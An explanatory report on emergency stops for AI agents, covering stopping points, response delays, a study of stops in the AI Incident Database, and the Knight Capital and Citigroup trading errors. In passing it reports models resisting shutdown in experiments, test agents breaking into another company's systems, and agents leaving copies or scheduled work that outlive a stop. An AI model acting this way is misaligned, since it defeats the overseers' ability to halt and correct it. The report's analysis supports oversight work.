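# Shutting down AI systems in time: the limits of emergency stops when harm is fast or distributed

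## What an emergency stop has to do, and how fast

An emergency stop is any action that halts a running AI system because of danger. Refineries, chemical plants and escalators have long had similar stops. The question of an equivalent for AI became pressing once companies gave AI systems access to email, bank accounts, files and networks, because a fault could then cause a payment or a deleted record as well as a wrong answer. In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations that use such systems to keep a way to shut them down quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*.

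An emergency stop prevents only the harm that would have happened after it takes effect. Its value therefore depends on the response delay, which is the time from the start of the harm until the stop takes effect. It also depends on residual harm, which continues after the stop because of actions already sent, copies already made or damage already done.

The hard cases mostly involve agents. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, "with little to no human oversight" according to the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a conference statement of research priorities. The model itself only produces output. When an agent sends an email, the model outputs a request, and an ordinary program with access to the email account carries it out. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, concludes that conventional measures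 will halt this program whatever the model produces, because the program is conventional software. This matters because some models have resisted shutdown in controlled experiments, though the experiments do not show that such behaviour is common.

An AI agent usually involves several parties. The developer builds the model, the deployer puts the system to use and runs it, and the monitor, which may be a person, a team or software, watches it for danger. For example, a retailer might rent a model from a developer, write its own program around it, give the resulting agent access to a bank account and pay a security firm to watch the logs. The retailer is the deployer and the security firm is the monitor, but the bank may be the first to notice a problem with the payments. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how the European Union's AI Act divides duties among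 the companies that supply models, those that supply finished systems and those that deploy them. It argues that agents widen the gaps in what each of these parties knows about the others' part of the system.

### Where a system can be halted

Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent, from the model down to the electricity supply, and finds that a halt at any one of them can leave something else running. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written with colleagues at the research centre CSET, likewise describes a series of levels, each with an owner who is technically able to act there. The table sorts the main stopping points into five groups.

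| Point of the stop | What the stop achieves | Who usually controls it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model service, which answers the program's requests | The model produces no new output | The developer | The program, with instructions it has already received |
| The program that runs the agent | The agent takes no further steps | The deployer or its cloud company | Work handed to other programs; a copy of the program elsewhere |
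| Credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let an agent use an account or service | Accounts and services refuse the agent | The deployer or the service in question | Actions the service has already accepted; access through other credentials |
| Network access | The agent cannot reach outside systems | The deployer or a network operator | Programs on the same machine; work already sent out |
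| The computers, including their processors and power | Everything on those machines halts | The cloud company, data centre or power utility | Copies on other machines; effects in other organisations' systems |

At each of these points, an operator can make a narrow stop or a broad one, such as blocking one network address or many, or disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader stops may disrupt more unrelated activity. They still see a case for broad action when an agent has left its contained environment without the deployer's knowledge, because a narrow stop requires knowing where to apply it.

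An agent may delegate parts of a task to sub-agents, each with a key derived from its own, and a stop that withdraws only the original agent's key can leave the sub-agents running. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes contractual controls on agents, describes a form of revocation that invalidates every credential down the chain of delegation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from permanently removing its identity. After revocation alone, an agent may keep its registration and its standing with other services, and can become a danger again later. Removal works across organisations only if the central system that manages identities notifies every connected service.

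Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes what a thorough shutdown of an AI agent under test would involve. The agent may already have scheduled a future task or started a program that runs independently of it. Stopping the agent can also set off new activity, because a program may be set to start a task when the agent's regular signal fails to arrive. Lu proposes keeping a protected record of everything an agent starts or delegates. To carry out a stop, a controller uses the record to find the related work, cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and withdraw access. It must disable any task triggered by a missing signal before it halts the agent. A separate verifier then checks for processes still running and access still open. If the record has gaps, the controller must either miss some of the work or halt unrelated tasks along with it.

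Organisations can rehearse such a shutdown. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are doing nothing. The drill should cover agents that work together, because testing agents one at a time can miss what they will do as a group.

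### The response delay

The response delay *T* has four parts:

*T* = noticing + tracing + deciding + executing

Noticing lasts from the start of the harm until a monitor recognises it. The NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States have warned that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Slow harm can also escape notice. Perez describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task through a series of reasonable steps, none of which would justify an alarm. Software can still detect a pattern in this drift. Perez cites an experiment by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which an automated monitor detected 94.7 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. If a warning comes before the harm and someone acts on it, this part of the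 delay disappears.

Tracing means finding out which agent is responsible, where it runs and who can halt it. When the US security company CrowdStrike launched a product for terminating agents in November 2026, Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reported that Ariel Parnes of the rival firm Mitiga said the hard part was knowing in time which agent to stop. A rival has an interest in saying so, but Feldgoise and colleagues also begin their questions for officials who might order a stop by asking where the incident originates, what least disruptive measure would halt it, who owns that measure and how to reach them.

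People can take a long time to decide to use an emergency stop, even when the danger is in plain view. Perez recounts an accident at Davis station near Boston on 27 February 2026, when a man fell at the foot of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, within reach of a marked, working stop button. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later. The transit authority ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. With AI systems, uncertainty about who has the authority to stop them adds to this hesitation. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should press the button when a company's software contains another company's model.

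Executing a stop covers the time from the decision to stop the system until the stop takes effect. This time is short if one deployer controls one program, but longer if a developer, a cloud company and several connected services must act together, or if the system must wind down in a certain order. Someone must also check that the stop has worked, because the delay continues if it has failed.

### Harm before and after the stop

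If a system does harm at a constant rate *r*, the harm before the stop is *rT*. With residual harm *R*, the total is

*H* = *rT* + *R*

Suppose a faulty agent sends two wrongful $50 payments every second. A 30-minute response delay lets through 3,600 payments worth $180,000, while a 30-second delay lets through 60 worth $3,000.

Dividing *T* into stages shows which improvements would reduce the loss most. If the 30 minutes consist of 20 for noticing, five for tracing, four for deciding and one for executing, a button that works instantly saves one minute, or $6,000, while a monitor that notices after two minutes instead of 20 saves $108,000. Much of the public discussion concerns the button, although executing the stop accounts for only a thirtieth of the loss in this example.

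Residual harm makes up a larger share of the total when the stop is faster. Suppose the agent also began by scheduling 200 further payments for the evening, which the bank will make unless someone cancels them. They add $10,000 to the loss in either case, which is about 5 per cent of the total after the slow stop and more than three quarters after the fast one. Past a certain speed, a deployer gains more from finding and cancelling work already under way than from shortening the delay further.

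If harm doubles every *d* minutes, the harm before the stop is proportional to 2^(*T*/*d*). A single copy of a program that doubles its number every ten minutes becomes 64 copies in one hour and 4,096 in two. Halving the response delay from two hours to one therefore divides the number of copies by 64, whereas halving the delay in the payment example would only halve the loss.

The total damage behaves in nearly the same way. If each copy does harm at the same rate *r*, the sum over the whole period is (*rd*/ln 2)(2^(*T*/*d*) − 1), and after several doublings the "− 1" hardly matters. About half of the total occurs in the last ten minutes before the stop. A monitor that raises the alarm only at a hundred copies does so after about 66 minutes, when more than half of the two hours has passed and nearly all of the harm is still to come. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an Effective Altruism Forum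 essay, notes more generally that exponential expansion often goes unnoticed at first and then escalates rapidly.

Growth also means that the stop has to be more thorough. If an operator halts 4,095 of the 4,096 copies and the last one keeps doubling at the same pace, there will be 4,096 again in two hours. This assumes that free computers remain available. In practice, growth slows when resources run out, so the formula describes the early phase, when a stop is still easy.

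Stopping, reversing and recalling are different, though people often expect one command to do all three. Stopping prevents further action. Reversing restores an earlier condition, as when a bank refunds a payment or an administrator recovers a deleted file from a backup. Recalling retrieves something that has left the deployer's control, such as a message, a confidential document or a copy of a program. A bank might return many of the 3,600 payments. If the agent had instead mailed out a list of customers' addresses, the deployer could ask recipients to delete it but could not make sure they did.

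Halting an agent at any of Perez's six sites does not undo effects it has already produced elsewhere, such as messages, orders and altered records. It may not end work in progress either. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has passed a payment instruction to another system. After the stop, the agent's dashboard may show no activity, but staff still have to find out whether the payment is pending or completed, and whether anyone can cancel it. The same article reports NCSC advice that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines that run their models, because ending the agent's own processes may not be enough.

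### Safe states

An emergency stop must be safe as well as fast, because an abrupt halt can itself do harm. In a chemical plant, for example, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check. If an operator cuts the power or closes a valve without regard to conditions inside the vessels, a reaction may run out of control, or pressure may build up until toxic or flammable gas escapes. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order to reach a safe state, meaning one in which a halted system, and whatever depends on it, does no further harm.

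Perez describes the layers that protect such a plant. Operators respond to alarms. If a measured quantity crosses a threshold, a separate system of sensors, control logic and valves shuts the process down. This automatic stop does not wait for a human decision. Relief valves and physical barriers back it up. Designers commonly arrange the equipment so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards the safe state. Standards for ordinary machinery distinguish an immediate cut of power from a controlled stop that removes the power afterwards. Attackers can also target the protective layer. In 2017 investigators found malicious software built to reprogram the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

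Stopping an AI system abruptly can do damage if other systems depend on its next step. An agent that halts halfway through moving customer records may leave both databases incomplete. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent managing electricity diverts it from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, and their capacity takes days to return. If a service has to continue, Lu proposes having a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests narrowing an agent's permissions where full termination would cause significant loss. In the payment example, that could mean immediately withdrawing the agent's right to make payments and winding down its other work in an orderly way. Cutting the power is the bluntest measure and may corrupt the logs that investigators need to find out what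 happened.

An orderly shutdown takes time, and the harm may continue until it is finished. A deployer can shorten the shutdown by working out the sequence beforehand, as a plant's engineers do, rather than during the emergency. *Can't we just unplug it?* observes that the more people rely on a system, the more of them have reason to oppose a stop. Their objections delay the decision to shut it down.

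### Perez's four questions

Engineering alone cannot settle who should have the power to stop an AI system. Perez proposes that any arrangement for halting a dangerous system must specify what can be stopped, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. He also applies these four questions to some 1,200 recorded incidents of AI harm and to forty laws, standards and other instruments.

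Perez's term "technical affordances" covers what can be stopped, including where the stop happens, how fast it is and what damage it may do. An escalator is a simple case because a button stops the steps, generally without danger. On a railway, stopping one train affects those behind it, so the stop must be coordinated across the line.

"Interruption authority" is permission to stop a system. Perez imagines an agent that controls a connected oven and lets it overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. The child can see the smoke but cannot intervene. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, but in a chemical plant only qualified operators may order a shutdown. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the operator in charge of a unit the authority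 to order one.

Perez calls the evidence that justifies a stop the "epistemic trigger". It can be a visible accident or a reading above a limit that engineers set years earlier. The kind of drift described above produces neither. "Epistemic standing" is about whose knowledge counts when starting, confirming or contesting a stop. Any bystander knows enough to judge an escalator accident. In a plant, the judgement requires certified expertise. On a railway, a passenger may raise an alarm that the driver and controllers then check.

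Only the first of these questions mentions speed, but the answers to the other three all add delay. A rule that demands strong evidence makes people slower to notice a danger, and they take longer to decide if a senior official must consent. Loosening these rules means more people will stop systems that were doing no harm. According to Perez, an agent's developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each halt part of the system but none can halt all of it, and knowledge of the danger is split among the developer, the deployer and the user. The party best placed to recognise the danger may have neither the authority to order a stop nor the technical means to carry one out.

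## How often harmful AI systems have been stopped

Most AI systems in the public record of AI harm kept running until the harm was done. Perez studied about 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue maintained by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, and kept the 1,213 in which an AI system was central to the harm. In 972 of them, or 80 per cent, he found no stop of any kind. In 340 of the 972, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the technology or the legal authority for it was missing.

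### How the study worked

The database collects reports of harms and near misses involving AI systems. Perez used the May 2026 version, which held 1,480 incidents dating from 2003 onwards. He developed his categories on 80 of them and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the remaining 1,400. For each incident, the models received a summary and up to eight reports. They first classified whether AI was central to the harm, which removed 187 incidents. They then classified the rest by what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether a stop would have been feasible.

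Perez fixed the categories before the models classified any of the 1,400 incidents. He chose the procedure for resolving disagreements after seeing how the models differed on 200 incidents, but registered it before applying it to the whole set. The procedure mattered because the models agreed on what had stopped the system in only 80 per cent of the retained incidents, and on feasibility in 60 per cent. Two coders would often agree by chance when most incidents involve no stop. On a scale that corrects for this, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.46 on what had stopped the system and 0.32 on feasibility.

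Perez does not count an apology, a later software patch or a lawsuit as a stop. In 2016 nothing interrupted a Tesla on Autopilot before it drove under a lorry and killed its driver. The same year, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. Perez does not count this as a stop either, although the mall withdrew its robots within days. Yet he does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. It is evidently hard to distinguish interrupting a harmful deployment from withdrawing a system afterwards.

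Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, as when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day because it was producing racist messages. Agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. Only 32 were technical cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a "kill switch". Some stops came very late. The 241 include the Boeing 737 MAX, which American regulators grounded in 2019 after its flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes. The stop rate of 20 per cent therefore does not measure how often a stop came in time.

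### Stops that nobody used

Perez calls a stop available if someone could have activated it, by pressing a switch or using an existing legal power. The escalator at Davis station had such a stop when it trapped a man in February 2026. He fell at 4:58 a.m., according to Atlanta Black Star's *'He Was Somebody'* (2026), and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. More than a dozen people passed him before then, and two briefly tried to help, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), which cites Boston press reports. The inspector on duty had started work at 4:45 and was doing the station's opening checks.

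Accounts differ on when anyone called for help. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) says a passer-by called emergency services about 18 minutes after the fall, while Infobae reports that nobody had called them when the employee arrived. Either way, the riders could see the man and were allowed to press the stop button, so engineering the button better or allowing more people to press it would not have helped.

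Bystanders do often intervene. Perez cites a study of security footage by Richard Philpot and colleagues, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine in ten public conflicts. But even people with training and a clear duty to use a stop may still fail to use it. Airline rules require pilots to break off a landing if the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3 per cent of such approaches, according to research for the Flight Safety Foundation that Perez cites.

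Operators sometimes have a reason to keep a stop inconspicuous. An emergency stop halts an escalator abruptly and can throw riders off balance, so Washington's transit authority, fearing pranks, at first avoided publicising its buttons. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Boston's authority publicised its buttons after the death at Davis, as Perez notes. A fellow rider quickly stopped the same escalator on 31 July, according to Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026), and the woman whose clothing had caught suffered a hand injury.

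The campaign may well have helped, but two accidents are not enough to show that it did. Video of the February death had circulated widely since May and may have taught riders about the button as well as any poster. The rider who pressed the button in the second accident was also well placed to act, because he or she was directly ahead of the woman, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026).

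### Stops that did not exist

Perez finds that in 506 of the 632 incidents where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was legal or institutional. The means to halt the system existed, but nobody had the authority to use it or to make the owner do so, and publicity cannot help then. His typical case is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend and that American courts have used in bail and sentencing decisions. Switching it off would have been technically trivial. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, and defendants challenged it, but the courts that heard the challenges let its use continue and no other body stepped in.

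In the other 126 incidents, the technology needed to stop the system did not exist. These include the Tesla and mall robot incidents, in which the machine could not recognise the hazard in time and no existing device could have done so for it. Perez classed no incident as impossible to stop in principle, but "possible in principle" includes stops that would have depended on technology nobody had yet built.

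The proportions reverse for physical harms and agentic systems, which matter most to an emergency stop. Legal authority was missing in 13 incidents of physical harm, and technology in 51. Among systems that Perez classes as agentic, the figures are 5 and 30. His agentic category covers any system that pursues an objective over several steps with little supervision, including self-driving cars and patrolling robots as well as software agents. Vehicles account for 15 of the 30 technical gaps, robots for eight and software agents for six. An official with full power to order a halt could not have used it in the moments before a car crash, when only a system that detected the danger and braked could have helped.

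The physical harms include some caused by chatbots and similar programs, which account for 18 of the 51 technical gaps, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice. For economic, societal and informational harms, the legal share is between 83 and 92 per cent, a large contrast with physical harms. Perez did not register this breakdown by harm and autonomy in advance and calls it exploratory.

### Autonomy and the stop rate

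The more autonomous a system was, the more often somebody stopped it. The table divides the incidents by autonomy. The numbers of stopped systems and unused stops are calculated from Perez's percentages and totals.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Stop absent: authority missing | Stop absent: technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 (18%) | 190 | 467 | 71 |
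| Assisting a human decision | 210 | 48 (23%) | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 (32%) | 47 | 5 | 30 |

In 47 of the 82 agentic incidents that were not stopped, a stop was available and nobody used it, so missing technology is only part of the problem with agentic systems. This count depends on the distinction between unused and absent stops, which is hard to draw. If a company could have shut down its own system but had no legal duty to, a coder may reasonably choose either label, and the two models' labels differed on this point in 273 of the 972 incidents that were not stopped. Where no other rule applied, Perez classed the stop as unused, so the total of 340 unused stops may be too high.

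The rising stop rate does not show that autonomy makes a system easier to stop or causes anyone to stop it. Perez offers two possible explanations, that institutions are warier of autonomous machines or that these machines are in fact more dangerous, and says the evidence does not show which is right. The type of harm does not explain the pattern, because the odds of a stop were about three times as high for agentic systems as for non-agentic ones even with harm held constant. The way incidents enter the database might explain it, however. For example, the news recorded in one entry was itself a stop, California's suspension of Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit. If self-driving cars generate more such entries than other systems do, their stop rate will look higher even if regulators are no quicker to act.

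The result is also weak evidence about the software agents that companies now deploy, because only 120 incidents were agentic and two thirds of those involved physical harm. The data end in May 2026, two months before agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted a stop: a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept returning to a political theme despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

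### How far the figures hold

The finding that authority is missing more often than technology depends heavily on one rule in Perez's protocol, which classifies harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people), as a legal gap. Perez classifies it this way on the grounds that victims chiefly lack a right, enforceable across borders, to have the material removed. He also notes that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance, which would justify calling many of the same cases technical.

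Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting all 249 as technical would lower the legal share of the 632 absent stops from 80 to 41 per cent. Excluding them from the total would make it 67 per cent. Perez reclassifies only the 78 cases in which the rule settled a disagreement, and gets 68 per cent. A lack of authority therefore still looks like the more common problem outside the disputed group, but the 80 per cent figure depends on how one classifies deepfakes. Deepfakes also fit awkwardly into a study of stopping AI systems, because halting the model would not take down a video that is already circulating.

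Coding errors are less of a threat to the overall count. Perez rechecked 24 incidents that the two models had coded the same way, and changed the coding of five. He deliberately chose harder and more serious cases, so the result doesn't imply that a fifth of all the codings are wrong, but it does show that both models can make the same mistake. The models agreed on 677 incidents without his rules or judgement, and 83 per cent of these had no stop. When he resolved the disputed cases the other way, the share without a stop in the whole set rose from 80 to about 86 per cent.

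The larger uncertainty is which events reach the database. It contains only reported incidents, and public harms such as deepfakes attract more reports than quiet failures inside a company. A stop that works early may leave no harm to report. The database accepts near misses but does not label them consistently, so nobody knows how many it holds. If people stopped 800 of 1,000 dangerous episodes in time, and the database recorded one in forty of those but two in five of the remaining 200, it would hold 20 stopped episodes and 80 unstopped ones. The recorded stop rate would be 20 per cent, although the true rate was 80 per cent. Harm that nobody notices distorts the record in the opposite direction, because it is neither stopped nor reported. The figure of 80 per cent without a stop therefore applies only to reported failures, and the share among all dangerous episodes could be much lower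 or somewhat higher.

In June 2026, between the two accidents at Davis, an escalator in Cambridge, next to Boston, trapped someone by their loose clothing. Passers-by pressed the emergency stop, and firefighters and transit staff freed the person unhurt. This success could easily have escaped notice. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026), a short notice, mentions it to remind riders where the stop buttons are.

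## Harm within minutes: Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, traded for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Staff saw unusual trading as soon as the market opened and began trying to fix it. Unlike the riders at Davis station, who could see what was wrong but did not press the button, they did not know what to switch off. The program was conventional software with no AI in it, but the case is useful here because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated it closely, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) shows how the time was spent. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

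### A missed server and 97 e-mails

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. Part of this trading went through SMARS, a program that received customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. Such a program must count the shares it has already bought or sold so that it stops once it has filled the customer's order.

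SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved Power Peg's counter of traded shares to an earlier point in the program and did not test the function afterwards. The move broke Power Peg, so if anything activated it again, it would keep sending orders no matter how many shares it had already traded.

In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. On 27 July technicians began copying the code to SMARS's eight servers in stages, but one technician missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, so nobody noticed. A flagged order would run the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

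The first signs were 97 e-mails that an internal system began sending staff at about 8:01 a.m. They named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30, or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards. The first e-mail came about 89 minutes before the opening, roughly twice as long as the faulty trading lasted.

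### Why nobody stopped it sooner

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. SMARS sent millions of orders in response to 212 customer orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. It averaged about 1,500 trades a second. (The SEC (2013) press release gives 4 million as the number of orders, but the SEC's legal order gives it as the number of completed trades.) By the end, Knight owned roughly $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others without owning them, and would have to buy them back.

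Knight's senior staff noticed the problem almost immediately. At the market opening, they saw large positions building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. Because several sources fed this account, nobody could quickly tell which one was responsible. The monitoring screen made this harder because it fell behind when trading was heavy, produced inaccurate reports, and gave no automatic alerts. It also showed positions without their limits, so staff had to know the limits already.

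Knight had no procedure for an incident of this kind. It relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to the previous version is a natural first response when trouble starts on the day of a release, but here the previous version contained Power Peg, so new customer orders activated it on those servers as well.

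Disconnecting SMARS would have ended the trading whatever the cause. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, somebody would have had to cut off a program that handled at least 1 per cent of American share trading, and leave customers' orders unfilled, based on a confusing screen. Staff spent nearly all of the 45 minutes tracing the fault and deciding what to do.

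### What a faster stop would have saved

Knight Capital lost $460 million over 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a stop after five minutes would have limited the loss to roughly $50 million.

The average is only a guide, because the order gives the total loss but no breakdown by minute. The later minutes may have cost more, because removing the new code spread the fault to more servers and Knight's own trading moved prices against it. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10 per cent while Knight accounted for more than half of the volume. A buyer who drives up a price pays more for each further share, and loses that extra amount if the price falls back. If each additional share moved the price by the same amount, the loss would grow with the square of the time, and the first five minutes would account for 1/81 of the total, or less than $6 million. However, Knight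 had received the 212 orders before the opening, so the eighth server may have been running at full speed from the first minute.

Knight's final loss was not yet known when the orders stopped. The firm still held about $6.65 billion of positions, counting purchases and short sales together, and the residual harm depended on the prices at which it could close them. Some parties on the other side of its completed trades had also received worse prices than they would have without Knight's orders.

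Exchanges can undo trades, but only in limited circumstances. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) lets an exchange cancel a member's unexecuted orders in several situations, but its provision for revoking completed trades concerns malfunctions in the exchange's own systems, so a fault in a member's program would not qualify.

The losses brought Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight's shares lost three quarters of their value in two days, and the company later merged with Getco, a rival that had helped rescue it, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013).

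### Limits that act before an order leaves

Markets have several kinds of control, which act at different moments.

| Control | When it acts | Who operates it | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Before an order leaves the firm | The trading firm | Errors too small to reach the limit |
| Cancellation of all orders | After an order leaves, before it becomes a trade | The trading firm or the exchange | Completed trades |
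| Market-wide trading halt | After trades have moved prices | The exchanges together | Completed trades |

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the positions built up but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about one second. Even a limit of $100 million, loose enough to avoid most false alarms, would have taken effect after about 40 seconds, by which time Knight would have lost about $7 million at the average rate. Either limit would have worked without anyone having to find the missed server.

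US law already required such controls. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and Knight had to comply from July 2011, or a few months later for some provisions. The rule requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. Knight capped the price of its orders, but the cap did not cover orders for the exchange's opening auction that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 had. One of its trading groups had a system that would automatically stop certain strategies if their losses grew too large. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight and imposed a $12 million penalty.

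The SEC also noted that Knight lacked a simpler check, which would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. SMARS received 212 orders and sent out millions, so this check would not have needed a carefully chosen dollar threshold.

European rules go further in controlling repetition, which makes them a close fit for the Power Peg fault. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a trading firm to limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends. The firm must also count how often an automated strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

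Pre-trade limits work only if people cannot override them. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London-based securities firm meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the wrong field, creating a list of orders worth $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Limits that could not be overridden stopped $248 billion of the orders, and another system rejected a further $7 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that was set to sell the shares gradually over the rest of the day.

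During the selling, four automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. The desk covering for absent monitoring staff received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none of them, although it was trying to find out why the market was falling. The trader noticed a strange figure on a risk screen at 9:07, about ten minutes after the selling began, and managed to cancel everything at 9:10 after several attempts. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. A second monitoring team sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the cancellation.

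The algorithm's slow pace helped as much as anyone's alertness. It had sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion in 14 minutes, which gave the trader time to discover the mistake. According to the FCA, a limit on the total value of the list would have prevented the whole incident. The firm's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013.

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), distinguishes hard blocks from soft ones. It describes a hard block as one that neither the trader nor the trading desk can override. It recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as retyping the order, and warns against traders splitting a blocked order into smaller ones that pass.

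### Cancelling orders already sent

Once an order has left the firm, it may wait at the exchange until someone accepts its price. The European Commission requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of these waiting orders immediately, at every exchange they use. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a firm may combine procedures and switches across different systems instead of using one physical button, provided that a single decision leads to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any chosen part of them.

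This function alone would have done little at Knight, because many of its orders became trades almost at once and SMARS would have replaced any that were cancelled. The regulation therefore also requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm itself without disrupting the market. Other provisions deal with the stages that took longest at Knight. A firm must be able to identify the algorithm behind each order, its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event, and compliance staff must always be able to reach someone with access to the cancellation function.

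### Trading halts and whether they work

A trading halt stops innocent firms as well as those at fault. The United States introduced market-wide halts after the crash of 1987. Under the present rules, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 share index pauses trading on all American exchanges for 15 minutes. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports only one market-wide halt, in October 1997, before the four in March 2020. Market-wide halts therefore played no part in the Knight case. Knight was buying some stocks and selling others, so the effects on an index would have partly cancelled out.

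Critics object that a trading halt can speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt. Investors who fear being unable to sell may rush to sell before trading stops, as Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) explains. In an economic model of this "magnet effect" described by MIT Sloan, investors become less willing to hold shares as a halt approaches, because they will have to keep them during the halt whatever news arrives. The price must then fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer.

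The example critics cite most is China, which introduced market-wide trading halts in January 2016. The first threshold paused trading for 15 minutes, and the second, at 7 per cent, ended it for the day. Within four trading days the market reached both thresholds twice and lost more than a tenth of its value. The authorities then suspended the scheme.

The American trading halts of March 2020 seem to have worked better. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study published by the exchanges' own trade body, found that prices steadied and trading became cheaper after the halts. It also found that traders were less aggressive just before the halts, whereas the magnet effect predicts the opposite. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that traders also bought more of the stocks that had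 fallen furthest. It concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market.

The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold. This is weak evidence for the magnet effect, because falls that slow down before 7 per cent never trigger a halt, so the ones that do will tend to be accelerating. The Golub Center also cites the New York Stock Exchange's finding that on three of the four days the market stayed near the 7 per cent mark for most of the session after the halt. Nobody knows what would have happened without a halt. Four halts in one month, all during the same pandemic, cannot settle the matter, but together with the Chinese case they suggest that the result depends a good deal on a scheme's thresholds.

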